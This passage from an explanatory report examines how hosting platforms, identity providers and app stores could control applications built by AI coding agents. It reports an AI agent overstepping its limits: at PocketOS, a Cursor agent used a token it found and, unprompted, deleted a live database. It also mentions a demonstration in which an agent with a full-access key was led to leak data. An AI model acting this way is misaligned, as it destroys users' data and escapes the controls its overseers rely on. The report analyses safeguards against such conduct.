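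The platform also has to recognise either the vulnerable version or the attack. In May the attacks were hard to recognise, but a host could still have identified the vulnerable versions and refused new applications that used them. A version check fails when the host can't read the list of packages, as Railway found. It would probably also fail if an agent copied the vulnerable code into the application's own files, because the copy would have no version number.

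Finally, many applications have to share the component, so that one repair or rule works for all of them. Most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found were in code an agent had written for a single application. But agents repeat their mistakes, and an app builder could treat a repeated mistake much like a flaw in a shared package. If someone reported a faulty access rule that Lovable's agent often writes, Lovable could search its other projects for the same rule. It would have to make the repair more carefully than Vercel made an upgrade, because a rule that exposes patients' appointments in one application may be correct in another.

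## Identity and permissions for agents and the applications they build

Firewalls and version checks stop known attacks on faulty code. Identity platforms can limit the damage from faults that nobody has found yet, because they control what a program can reach. If the clinic's booking tool can edit the staff calendar but has no access to the manager's email, an attacker who takes over the tool can't use it to read her email.

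### Who is asking, what they may do, and for whom

When Google receives a request to move Amira's appointment in the staff calendar, it has to establish who sent the request (authentication), whether that sender may change appointments (authorisation), and on whose behalf the sender is acting (delegation). Here the booking tool sent the request, and it acts for the manager, who gave it permission to edit events. A correctly identified program can still have far more access than it needs.

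The manager, the finished tool and the agent that builds it need different access. The manager needs full control of the clinic's accounts. While the agent is working, it needs to change the code and a test copy of the database, but it doesn't need to delete live patient records. The finished tool needs to read and write appointments for as long as it is online, but it never needs to change its own code.

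A shared credential erases these differences. Suppose the manager gives the agent a key to her hosting account, and the agent copies the key into the finished tool to get a feature working. The host now receives the same key from the manager, the agent, the tool and anyone who steals it. The host's records can't show which of them deleted a table, and the host can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the tool's.

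Sharing of this kind seems to be common. Descope, which sells login software, cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 22% of teams treated agents as independent identities and most relied on shared keys. Giving an agent too much access is dangerous even when no one else holds its key. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes a 2025 demonstration in which an agent with a full-access Supabase key could be led to disclose private data.

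### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS supplies software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 a Cursor agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent deleted the live database, which Railway hosted, and the backups seemed to disappear too. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

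The agent had found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion of the volume, the storage that held the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway accepted the request because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from the customer's own scripts.

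This token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, though Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have saved the database. PocketOS wanted a script to change web-address settings in its live environment, and The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, points out that even a project token can delete volumes in the environment it covers. None of these tokens restricted which actions a program could take within its scope. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but designed that option for other companies' applications.

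Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's request to delete one took effect immediately. Railway then changed this to delay both kinds of deletion by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

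The delay is a good safeguard because it works even if the agent holds a powerful token and nobody is supervising it, but someone still has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deleted the clinic's database at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday evening, before anyone came back to work. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. An agent with the database password could empty the patients table without deleting the volume, and the clinic would then need a backup.

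Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a dedicated Railway service. The user logs in with a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so his claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent also used an old token it found in a file to bypass the routes Railway had designed for agents, so customers need to delete such tokens as well as adopt the new service.

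### A calendar permission from request to withdrawal

When the manager connects the staff calendar through OAuth, she approves specific kinds of access, called scopes, and Google issues a token that covers only those. Google can refuse at every step:

| Step | What happens | What Google can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Someone registers the tool with Google and receives an ID for it | To keep the ID active if the tool breaks its rules |
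| Request | The manager clicks "Connect calendar", and the tool sends her browser to Google with its ID and the scopes it wants | An unknown ID, or a return address that doesn't match the registration |
| Consent | Google checks that she is logged in, then shows her the tool's name and the access it wants | An unverified tool that has used up its allowance of users |
| Token | Google sends back a one-time code, which the tool exchanges for a token | A code that has expired or that another program sends |
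| Use | The tool sends the token with each request to read or change an event | Anything outside the approved scopes, such as reading her email |
| Expiry | The token stops working, typically after an hour, and the tool uses a longer-lasting one to get a replacement | The replacement |
| Revocation | The manager removes the tool's access in her account settings, or Google cancels it | All further requests |

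The token links the tool, the access it has and the person it acts for. It doesn't identify the agent that wrote the tool, and Google doesn't need to know whether an agent was involved.

A valid token can still allow more than the tool needs. The usual permission to edit events covers the manager's private events as well as the clinic's bookings. After Google revokes the token, the tool still has any data it already copied, such as a year of appointments saved in its own database.

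### Google's rules for unverified applications

How much Google checks an application depends on the scopes it requests. The times below come mainly from Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Google does not guarantee them.

| Check | When it applies | What Google wants to establish | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | The application shows its own name and logo | The name, logo and web address represent it accurately | Often minutes, otherwise 2 to 3 business days |
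| Sensitive scopes | For example, reading calendar events | It has an honest purpose and asks for no more access than it needs | 10 business days |
| Restricted scopes | For example, full access to a Gmail mailbox | It also handles and deletes data securely | 6 weeks |

Google's *Sensitive scope verification* requires a developer requesting a sensitive scope to explain why a narrower one would not be enough and to provide a video of the application using the data. The application also needs a public home page, a privacy policy and a web domain the developer can prove they own, but source code is not on Google's list of requirements.

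These checks can catch an agent that requests more access than its application needs. Suppose the clinic's agent adds appointment reminders using SMTP, an old standard for sending email. With Gmail, this requires a scope that also allows the tool to read and permanently delete messages. Google considers that scope excessive for an application that only sends mail, and would require a send-only scope. A tester who received the reminder would not have noticed the extra access.

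Google warns users when an unverified application requests sensitive or restricted scopes. Once 100 people have approved the application, Google disables sign-in for new users, and the developer can't reset the count. If Google rejects an application, the scopes Google has not approved stop working.

Many small applications never need verification. Google exempts applications for personal use by fewer than 100 people, applications still in testing, and internal applications that only members of one organisation use. Internal applications also don't show the warning. Test-mode access lapses after seven days, however, according to Nango, which sells ready-made connections between applications.

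The clinic's tool would probably be exempt, because only people who give the tool access to their Google accounts count toward the limit. A clinic with five staff calendars and 4,000 patients counts as five users. If the manager offered the tool to other clinics of the same size, she would reach the limit at 20 clinics, which might have 80,000 patients in total. The limit is a poor measure of how many people a flaw could harm, but it stops an unverified application from gaining access to thousands of Google accounts.

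The warning can appear again if an approved application starts requesting a new sensitive scope. This helps Google notice when an agent adds features that need more access, such as sending email from a calendar tool. But if the agent rewrites the page that displays the appointments, the scopes stay the same and nothing prompts Google to review the application again.

An app builder could also register with Google once and let all its customers' applications connect through that registration. The manager would have less to set up, but Google would be checking the app builder rather than the clinic's tool. If Google cancelled the registration because of one abusive application, the others would lose access too.

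### Microsoft's reliance on administrators

Microsoft gives each organisation's administrator more of the decision. Under the default described in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, an employee needs an administrator's approval before an application can read their work calendar or email, or all the files they can reach. This default applies to new organisations and to others that let Microsoft manage the setting.

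Microsoft tightened the default in stages. In August 2025 it blocked employees from approving four permissions for files and sites, and that autumn it added 20 more for mailboxes, calendars and Teams, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025). Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) announced that the company would extend the restrictions again from June 2026. Microsoft left existing approvals in place, as Supabase did with its old tables.

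Microsoft also uses publisher verification, which confirms that the organisation behind an application is authentic. If an organisation turns on a risk-based setting, its employees can't approve most applications that come from unverified publishers, were registered by another organisation after 8 November 2020, and request more than basic sign-in details. A verified publisher gets a blue badge on the consent screen. Microsoft's *Publisher verification* acknowledges that the badge doesn't indicate an application's quality. A verified company can therefore still publish a tool that leaks its customers' calendars.

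Administrator consent works best when the administrator is not the person who wants the application. In a company with an IT department, the IT staff can ask why a lunch-ordering tool needs access to calendars. At the clinic, the manager is probably also the administrator, so she would be approving her own request. Microsoft's default covers small applications that Google would exempt, but it adds little protection in small organisations.

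### Accounts that agents can open

OAuth usually starts with an account that the user already has. In April 2026 Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe introduced a protocol that lets an agent open a new one. Suppose a developer has logged in to Stripe and asks a coding agent to publish a booking tool at a new web address. Cloudflare describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs a command that lists the services available through Stripe, and picks Cloudflare's hosting and domain registration.
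2. Stripe attests to the developer's identity, which means that it tells Cloudflare who has logged in.
3. Cloudflare creates an account for the developer. If one already exists under the same email address, the developer approves access to it through OAuth instead.
4. Cloudflare returns a token, which Stripe's software stores and the agent uses to publish the tool.
5. Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token, so that the agent can buy the domain without ever receiving the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

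The developer must accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to add a payment method or approve some actions. Apart from these steps, the agent can open an account and put a website online on its own. In May 2026, the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required people to open accounts themselves, according to InfoQ (2026).

The spending limit applies to each provider separately. Stripe had 49 providers by June, so an agent that used all of them could spend up to $4,900 a month under the default. Banna announced in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that users could set their own limit for each provider. Stripe also introduced separate credentials for development and live systems, and agents use the development ones by default.

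That default should help prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, provided the agent can't find the live credentials. But one command in Stripe's documentation writes a project's credentials into a file on the user's computer. An agent with access to that computer could read the file, so the user still has to be careful about which credentials it contains.

Stripe attests to Cloudflare that someone has logged in to a particular Stripe account, and Cloudflare can bill them using the payment token. Cloudflare then has an account it can suspend and a payment record that investigators may be able to follow. It can't be sure that the person owns the Stripe account, because someone with a stolen login could get the same attestation. Cloudflare also lets any platform with logged-in users take Stripe's role, so an attestation is only as reliable as that platform's checks.

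One commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that registering domains by hand had been holding back their fraud. The spending limit would do little to slow a fraudster, because a phishing page needs only a cheap domain and very little hosting. The limit mainly protects honest users from large bills.

No step in the protocol examines the booking tool, so the token works the same whether the tool protects patients' records or exposes them. Cloudflare could add a security check when the agent publishes the tool, but that would be a separate control.

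### Separate identities for agents

In the Stripe process, the agent acts through the user's accounts. Microsoft and Okta, a company that manages employees' logins, now sell products that give each agent its own identity.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID was generally available by June 2026. It lets a company register an agent, grant it a defined set of permissions and refuse its sign-ins if Microsoft rates it as high-risk. Every agent needs a human sponsor, and the company can set the role to transfer automatically if the sponsor leaves. Some protections cost extra. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) ties access conditions and risk detection for agents to the Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7 products, with the rollout starting in July.

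In August 2026 Okta (2026) added a feature called Agent SSO to its standard login product, which more than 20,000 customers use. It relies on Cross App Access, an open protocol that extends OAuth. Suppose an employee asks Claude to look something up in the company's Supabase account:

1. Claude asks Okta for access to Supabase on the employee's behalf.
2. Okta checks the company's rules for that agent and that employee.
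3. If the rules allow it, Okta issues a short-lived grant.
4. Supabase accepts the grant and issues its own token to Claude.

The employee never handles a permanent key or sees a consent screen, because an administrator has already made the decision. The administrator can also change the rules for Claude in one place rather than in every application.

Both the agent and the application have to support the protocol. WorkOS, which sells login tools to software companies, points out that each application must build its own side of the exchange. The underlying standard was still a draft in May 2026. Okta's list of supported applications includes Supabase, Slack, Notion and others. However, an agent that finds an old key in a file can still use it without going through Okta.

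Agent SSO also does little to control what an agent does after it connects. Okta's product comparison lists "N/A" for Agent SSO under "What can they do?" Access reviews, approval steps and a switch for shutting an agent down come with Okta for AI Agents, a separate subscription. Supabase's own permissions, for example, still have to stop Claude from deleting a table.

These products suit organisations that have someone to manage identities, which most small clinics don't. They cover the agents that employees use, but not the applications those agents build. If a company deleted an agent's identity, a booking tool the agent had already published would stay online and keep whatever access it had.

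Standards bodies have not gone as far as the companies. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard that the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol builds on. OpenID Connect lets one service pass a logged-in user's identity to another, but it doesn't cover whether the software that user publishes is safe.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for agents, and in February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses, but in November a project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents was still only planned. NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity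 agency, completed recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). None of this work yet requires hosting platforms to give agents separate identities.

### Sound permissions and unsound code

A booking tool with the right permissions can still expose patient data. Suppose the clinic's tool has its own identity, can edit the staff calendar but nothing else in the Google account, and uses tokens that expire within an hour. The manager then asks for a page where patients can see free slots. The agent writes one that sends the whole day's calendar to each patient's browser but displays only the free slots. Anyone who inspects the data can read other patients' names and reasons for visiting.

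Google would accept every request because the tool has permission to read the calendar, so the permission system would not alert the manager that the page was leaking data. The permissions would still reduce the harm, since the page can't leak her email and she can stop the tool from fetching new appointments as soon as she learns of the problem. The tool also has its own identity, so records of its requests can help establish which appointments it fetched and when.

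Google requires a security assessment in one case, when an application requests restricted data and can access it through a server. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, an independent assessor approved by Google must assess the application at least once a year. The depth of the assessment depends on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and other signs of risk. In the most thorough tier, the assessor also inspects the live cloud systems. The developer must fix serious flaws to pass, and Google may suspend access if a critical flaw remains.

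An assessment of this kind might find the leaking page, but the clinic would not need one because Google classifies reading calendar events as sensitive rather than restricted. Even if the clinic did need a yearly assessment, the agent could add the page a month after one, eleven months before the next.

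## App store review as a precedent

Apple inspects each new version of an iPhone application before anyone can download it from the App Store, which is a stricter check on changes than Google's yearly assessment. This makes the store an obvious model for people who want hosting platforms to inspect applications too.

### From submission to removal

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to offer patients an iPhone app. She joins Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year, and receives a certificate for signing her app. The signature lets Apple trace malware to the account that submitted it. She then uploads the finished app as a package, with a description, screenshots and details of the data it collects. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require her to supply a demo account and keep her back end running, so that a reviewer can log in.

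Automated tools scan the package for malware. A reviewer then opens the app, compares it with its description and considers whether it needs the permissions it requests. If Apple rejects it, the manager gets a message citing the rule she broke. She can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. In Wiseday's *Apple won't let me show my app*, the developer of a planning app suspects that reviewers choose an issue from a menu and that software drafts the reply. Updates to the package go through the same process, but changes on the clinic's own server do not.

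Apple can also remove an app after approving it. The latest totals are in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. For 2024, MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) gives the submissions and rejections, and AppleInsider gives the removals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Submissions reviewed** | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
| **Submissions rejected** | 1.93 million (25%) | 2.09 million (23%) |
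| **Apps removed** | 82,509 | 166,899 |

The submissions Apple rejected in 2025 included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). This total of about two million isn't a count of dangerous apps, since a developer may submit the same app several times and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. About 1.35 million rejections cited the rules on performance, which cover crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, and 151,159, or 7%, cited the section on safety.

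Removals doubled, but 72,271 of them came from a clean-up of outdated apps, and Apple cited fraud for another 90,608. Apple's rule that apps must protect users' data isn't among the ten reasons Apple cited most often for removals. The tenth reason accounts for 158 removals, so the data rule accounts for at most 158.

Developers appealed against 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, fewer than 2%. Apple says this is because most of the appeals concerned fraud or illegality, which may be true, but Apple judges appeals against its own decisions and outsiders can't check them. EU law also requires Apple to have a complaints procedure for businesses. Apple received 48 complaints through it in the year to July 2025 and took about four days to handle each, according to its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

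### Google Play and notarization

Google Play, the main store for Android phones, also combines automated and human review, and Google automated its checks before Apple did. Google also requires some new developers with personal accounts to run a closed test before publishing. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a log by one developer who builds apps with AI coding tools, describes how Google held back an app until 12 testers had stayed in the test for 14 days. This rule makes publishing disposable apps in bulk harder, but 12 people testing the clinic's app would probably see only a working booking form.

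Android users can install apps from other stores or straight from a website, so a refusal by Google has less effect than one by Apple. Google is extending identity checks to developers who publish outside its store.

Apple has a lighter check, called notarization, for software distributed outside the App Store. On the Mac, it is an automated malware scan, after which developers can offer the program on their own websites. The iPhone version adds some human review and applies in the European Union and Japan, where the law requires Apple to allow other app marketplaces. It uses only some of the App Store's rules, which are marked in Apple's guidelines. The rules against hidden features, code that changes an app after review, and poor data security apply, but the ban on pornography does not.

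In June 2026 Apple stopped naming the EU and Japan in this passage and instead referred to "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). That wording would let Apple add more markets without revising the passage again. Notarization lets Apple refuse an app that steals data even when another company sells it, but leaves that company to decide whether the app is tasteful or useful enough to stock.

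### What human reviewers add

The most careful examination of Apple's app review took place in court. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple for shutting other stores out of the iPhone, and a federal judge in California ruled in September 2021. Epic argued that Apple didn't need to be the only distributor because the phone's operating system already provided the protection that mattered.

The judge described four layers of defence. Apple scans for known malware, requires developers to sign their code, confines each app to a sandbox so it can't do things the user hasn't authorised, and reviews the app. The first three don't depend on who distributes the app. Epic was therefore right about most of the system, and the remaining dispute was over what the review adds.

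The judge found that human review adds protection against deception. A malicious app can pose as a dating service, ask for the user's photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The sandbox doesn't help, because the user agreed to share the photos. A human reviewer can notice that an app isn't what its description claims, or ask why a game of tic-tac-toe needs the camera. Apple's head of review also testified that his team had found new kinds of threat that the automated tools had missed. The judge concluded that distribution through a single store increases security, mainly by stopping this kind of deception.

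This is decent evidence, but it consists largely of testimony from Apple's executives and the two sides' hired experts. Nobody had compared similar apps with and without review. The judge declined to decide whether Android was less secure than the iPhone, since the two systems differ in other ways that could affect how much malware they get. A former head of App Review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015. The judge also noted that the number of rejections does not measure errors, because Apple can reject or approve an app for good or bad reasons.

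Apple had about 500 human reviewers at the time, and the judge criticised it for being slow to hire more or to adopt automated tools. If Apple still had 500, each working 230 days a year, the submissions of 2025 would come to about 79 per reviewer per day, or six minutes each. A reviewer could check in that time whether a booking app takes bookings, but could not study how the app works. Caddora's log records 13 rejections of the developer's submissions by the App Store, and seven concerned the name, words or pictures in the listing, which suggests that reviewers spend a good part of their time on presentation.

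The court also found that Apple had limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which appear harmless during review and change afterwards. WIRED exposed an example in 2026, a network of more than 400 connected websites and apps, many of which claimed to offer ordinary services such as language lessons or workout coaching. According to a researcher who analyzed the code, quoted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026), each newly downloaded app contacted a server, which determined whether to show that user the innocent version or one that made explicit sexual images from photos of real people. One trigger seemed to be arriving from an advertisement on Meta's platforms. The network had been publishing such apps for about a year.

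Apple's rules already banned both the images and the hidden feature. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple tightened the wording in October 2026. Tsai, who develops Mac software, objects that stricter wording doesn't help when reviewers can't detect the hidden feature, and that Apple can only punish it afterwards. He is right about apps like these, because the reviewer never receives the version that breaks the rules.

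### Why a reviewed app can still expose its database

Apple's review misses accidental security flaws as well as the deliberate concealment that WIRED investigated. In 2025 the security news site Cybernews examined about 156,000 iPhone apps and found more than 815,000 passwords, keys and other secrets in their code. In January 2026 a project called Firehound began publishing a list of App Store apps that exposed their users' data. The list soon had nearly 200 entries, many of them AI chatbots. Every app on it had passed Apple's review, but the list can't show how common such apps are, because Firehound searched specifically for them.

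These are two different failures. A secret in an app's code is inside the package the developer sends to Apple, so an automated scan like Netlify's could find it. Some of the secrets Cybernews counted were probably harmless, like the public keys Vercel's scanner caught, which may be why a store would hesitate to reject an app for containing one.

An open database is outside the app package. If the clinic's app were submitted to Apple, the reviewer would log in with the demo account, book an appointment and see it appear in the calendar. The patients' records would be on Supabase's servers, and the reviewer would have to query the database directly, as UpGuard did, to discover that anyone can read them.

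Apple's guidelines require "appropriate security measures" for users' information but leave the developer to provide them. With little extra work, Apple could test a little more by asking for two demo accounts and checking whether one can read the other's appointments. That would still miss a forgotten backup table, because the tester wouldn't know its name.

### The dispute over guideline 2.5.2

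Reviewing an app is of little use if the app can later become something else. Under Apple's guideline 2.5.2, apps may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Educational apps get a narrow exception if users can see and edit all of the code. Apple's developer licence also forbids downloaded code from changing an app's main purpose. Both rules are older than AI app builders, which write new code whenever a user requests it and show the result on the phone.

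Apple accepted Anything, an app builder, into the App Store in November 2025 and began blocking its updates in December. Replit published an update in January 2026 and then couldn't publish another. In March the news site The Information reported that Apple was holding back updates from Replit and a third company, Vibecode. Apple replied that it had no rule against vibe coding and was applying guideline 2.5.2, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*.

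Apple and Replit disagreed about previews. When Replit's agent finished an application, the phone displayed it in a web view, a browser window inside the Replit app. According to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*, Replit argued that the new code ran on a separate virtual machine and that the phone only showed a web page, as a social media app does when someone taps a link. Apple's reviewers rejected this argument at first, but the two sides then moved towards a compromise in which Replit would open previews in a separate browser. Apple indicated that Vibecode, another app, could expect approval if it stopped generating software for Apple devices.

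The vibe coding app Anything tried the browser solution too, but Apple refused it. Apple removed the app on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). The app returned on 3 April, but AppleInsider found that it had disappeared again within days. Its developers wrote that Apple had rejected all four technical approaches they tried, according to 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*. By then Apple was also objecting that Anything marketed itself as an app maker, according to Gadget Hacks' *Replit iPhone App Update Arrives After 4-Month App Store Review Issue*. The company behind Anything switched to taking requests by text message and building the apps on its own servers.

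Replit was more combative. At the end of April, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie and offered to prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). He complained that Apple had given no clear feedback on repeated submissions. Apple said it had stayed in contact with the developers, including at least three phone calls over two months.

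Two weeks later Masad announced that the companies had "worked things out", and Replit published its first update in four months. Hall (2026), in *iPhone vibe coding app ships first update in four months*, says it is unclear what changed. AppleInsider (2026) says neither company has disclosed whether Replit altered its previews. At that point Vibecode was still blocked, according to Gadget Hacks, and nothing further had happened in Anything's case since its second removal. Apple had published no guidance for app builders.

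### Security and Apple's own interests

Apple has a security reason for the rule. An app that can run any code it receives is an extreme case of the Jekyll and Hyde problem, and it would let one approved app act as a store for unreviewed ones. As 9to5Mac reads the rule, Apple seems willing to let apps help people build other apps, but not to let them run the results outside review. Lovable's app passed review without the same delays, apparently because Lovable had presented it from the start as a tool for making websites and web apps, which open in a browser.

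Apple also has money at stake. It takes a commission on many sales in iPhone apps and earns nothing from a web application that someone builds with Replit. App builders such as Replit also compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, which now includes agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Masad suspects the actual cause was a feature Replit added in December, which let people build and publish iPhone apps from their phones. During the dispute, Replit's app fell from first to third place among free developer tools on the App Store, which Replit blamed partly on the missing updates.

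Apple's commission can't fully explain its decisions. Apple steered Replit's previews into the browser, where it earns nothing, and let Vercel's v0 keep publishing updates while Replit was blocked. Security doesn't explain the offer to Vibecode well either. An iPhone app made with Vibecode would still need Apple's approval before strangers could get it from the App Store, so removing Vibecode's ability to make iPhone apps would protect few users from unreviewed code. It would, however, protect Xcode from a competitor and reduce the reviewers' work.

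Apple's enforcement of the rule is harder to defend than the rule itself. Apple was ready to accept browser previews from Replit but refused them from Anything. It also blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode while leaving their existing versions in the store. Tsai (2026), in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, asks why Apple would leave them there if they had been breaking a longstanding rule all along. If the previews were dangerous, users remained exposed to them for four months, and the developers could not ship other fixes during that time. Customers had raised the same objection to Railway's block on vulnerable packages.

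Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, has written that he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app and bad actors couldn't argue their way around the wording. He adds that this works only if the reviewer tells the developer what is wrong. The public record doesn't show whether Apple was protecting users or its own development tool, Xcode, and a company that both writes and applies a vague rule can easily use it for either purpose.

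### The 84% rise in submissions

Reports about this dispute often mention that App Store submissions rose by 84% and that developers waited up to 30 days for a review. The 84% comes from The Information, and Gadget Hacks describes it as the increase in a single quarter, without saying which earlier period it is measured against. Both figures appear in the OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage in a database of AI incidents. The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, so it would be wrong to cite either figure as an OECD finding.

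The 84% figure probably covers new apps rather than everything Apple reviews. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that submissions fell to a low of around 420,000 before rising again. Apple counts millions a year because it includes updates and repeat attempts. An 84% rise in new apps would therefore increase reviewers' work by much less than 84%. Apple's total rose by 17% in 2025. Growth in new apps has continued since. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported in July that submissions had doubled during the year while downloads lagged behind.

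The 30-day wait looks like an extreme case. In the summer of 2026, Wiseday waited three days for a review, though Apple still promised an answer within 24 to 48 hours. Wiseday also reported that even X, the social network, faced delays of a week or more. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that waits had lengthened to days more often than to weeks.

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, presented the growth as good news in June, telling developers that the store was receiving "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. The average for 2025 was already 1,039 an hour, so his remark is weak evidence of a surge. In the same week, Apple tightened its spam rule. It may now remove apps in crowded categories, such as flashlights and simple timers, if they "are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers", as MacRumors' *Apple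 Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports. This reduces clutter, and perhaps the review queue, but does not address security.

### Whether hosts could do the same

The case for copying Apple can be put as a short argument:

1. Apple inspects apps before iPhone users can install them from its store.
2. The inspection stops a good deal of harmful software.
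3. A hosting platform stands in the same place for web applications.
4. A host that inspected applications before publishing them would therefore stop a good deal of harm too.

The Epic ruling supports the second premise for deceptive apps, though not for careless ones. The third premise is the weak one.

Apple's refusal is powerful because in most countries people can't easily get the app anywhere else. A rejected developer who wants to reach iPhone users usually has to come back to Apple, whereas a customer rejected by a strict host can move to another. The comparison works better for app builders, since people like the clinic's manager seldom look for another host. Notarization depends on the iPhone blocking apps that Apple hasn't approved. Browsers open web pages without approval, so notarization wouldn't hold competing hosts to one minimum standard.

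The store also reviews a fixed package, and nobody can change the app on the phone without submitting a new one. Web applications change whenever the owner or the agent publishes, and there are far more of them. Apple handled about 25,000 submissions a day in 2025. Lovable alone gets about 100,000 new applications a day by Aikido's figure, not counting updates to existing ones. Reviewing the new applications at six minutes each would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 full-time staff. Human review on Apple's model is therefore possible only for a small selection, such as applications that hold medical records or have drawn complaints.

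Hosting platforms do have one advantage over app stores. The apps that WIRED found could fool Apple because the code that chose which version to show was on a server Apple couldn't inspect. If a hosting platform runs that server, it has the code for both versions and can look for it after a complaint.

Apple's reviewer and a database provider can also examine different things. Much of Apple's system protects the phone by limiting which photos, contacts and sensors an app can reach, and a reviewer can see each request for access. The clinic's main risk is that its database will give patients' records to a stranger, which no permission on Amira's phone can prevent. A database provider can read the database's access rules, which Apple's reviewer never sees. A provider that copied Apple's procedure and had somebody click through the booking form would waste that access.

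App store review is worth copying for its comparison of what an application claims to do with what it does. Apple has only the developer's description to go on, and a dishonest developer will write that description to satisfy the reviewer. An app builder can check the application against the original request instead. If the manager asked for a booking form and the finished application also collects passport numbers, an automated reviewer could ask her why.

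Finally, Apple can be strict because developers it refuses can still publish elsewhere. Apple makes this point in its guidelines: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." Hosting platforms are a large part of that alternative. If they adopted the store's rules on taste and quality, an application that Apple had rejected might have no outlet, and a rule against software with few customers would count against software for a clinic with forty patients. The judge in the Epic case found that Apple's exclusive position had harmed even the store itself, because Apple was under little pressure to improve it.

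The dispute with Replit shows why having that alternative matters. Masad could threaten to sue and wait out four months without an update because, as he said, Replit could survive losing its iPhone app. If the clinic's only host blocked its updates for four months, the manager could not repair the page that was leaking her patients' records.

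## Verifying publishers and suspending applications

Hosting platforms can't have a reviewer spend six minutes on every application, but they can verify who is publishing an application and take a harmful one offline. Neither control requires anyone to understand the code. Both suit the fake bank page, because its publisher wants to stay anonymous and its visitors lose nothing when it goes offline. They suit the clinic's booking tool less well. The clinic's manager would willingly prove her identity, but that wouldn't close the open table, and taking the tool offline would leave patients unable to book.

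### Android's identity check

In August 2025 Google announced that it would require Android developers to verify their identity, including those who distribute apps outside Google Play. The rule covers apps installed on certified devices, meaning those Google has approved to run its own services. Google describes a common scam in which a caller pressures someone into installing an app that then empties their bank account. When Google takes the app down, the scammer publishes another one anonymously. Identity checks should make it harder for the scammer to do this.

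Suppose the clinic's manager wants to offer patients an Android app from the clinic's own website. Under Google's *Android developer verification*, she opens a developer account, proves her identity with official documents and registers the app's package name, which is its unique identifier. She also uploads a copy signed with her private key to prove the app is hers. The account costs $25. If she registers as an organisation, she needs a business number, which is free but can take 28 days to arrive.

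Google says that verification collects no information about an app's content or functions, so an app with an open database can be registered as easily as a safe one. Developers can also automate registration once they have passed the identity check, so an agent could register a hundred apps in the manager's name without her reviewing any of them.

There are several ways around the check:

| Route | Government ID and fee | Limit |
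|---|---|---|
| **Limited distribution account**, for students and hobbyists | No | 50 devices |
| **Advanced flow**, a setting for experienced users | No | Each user must change the setting and wait a day |
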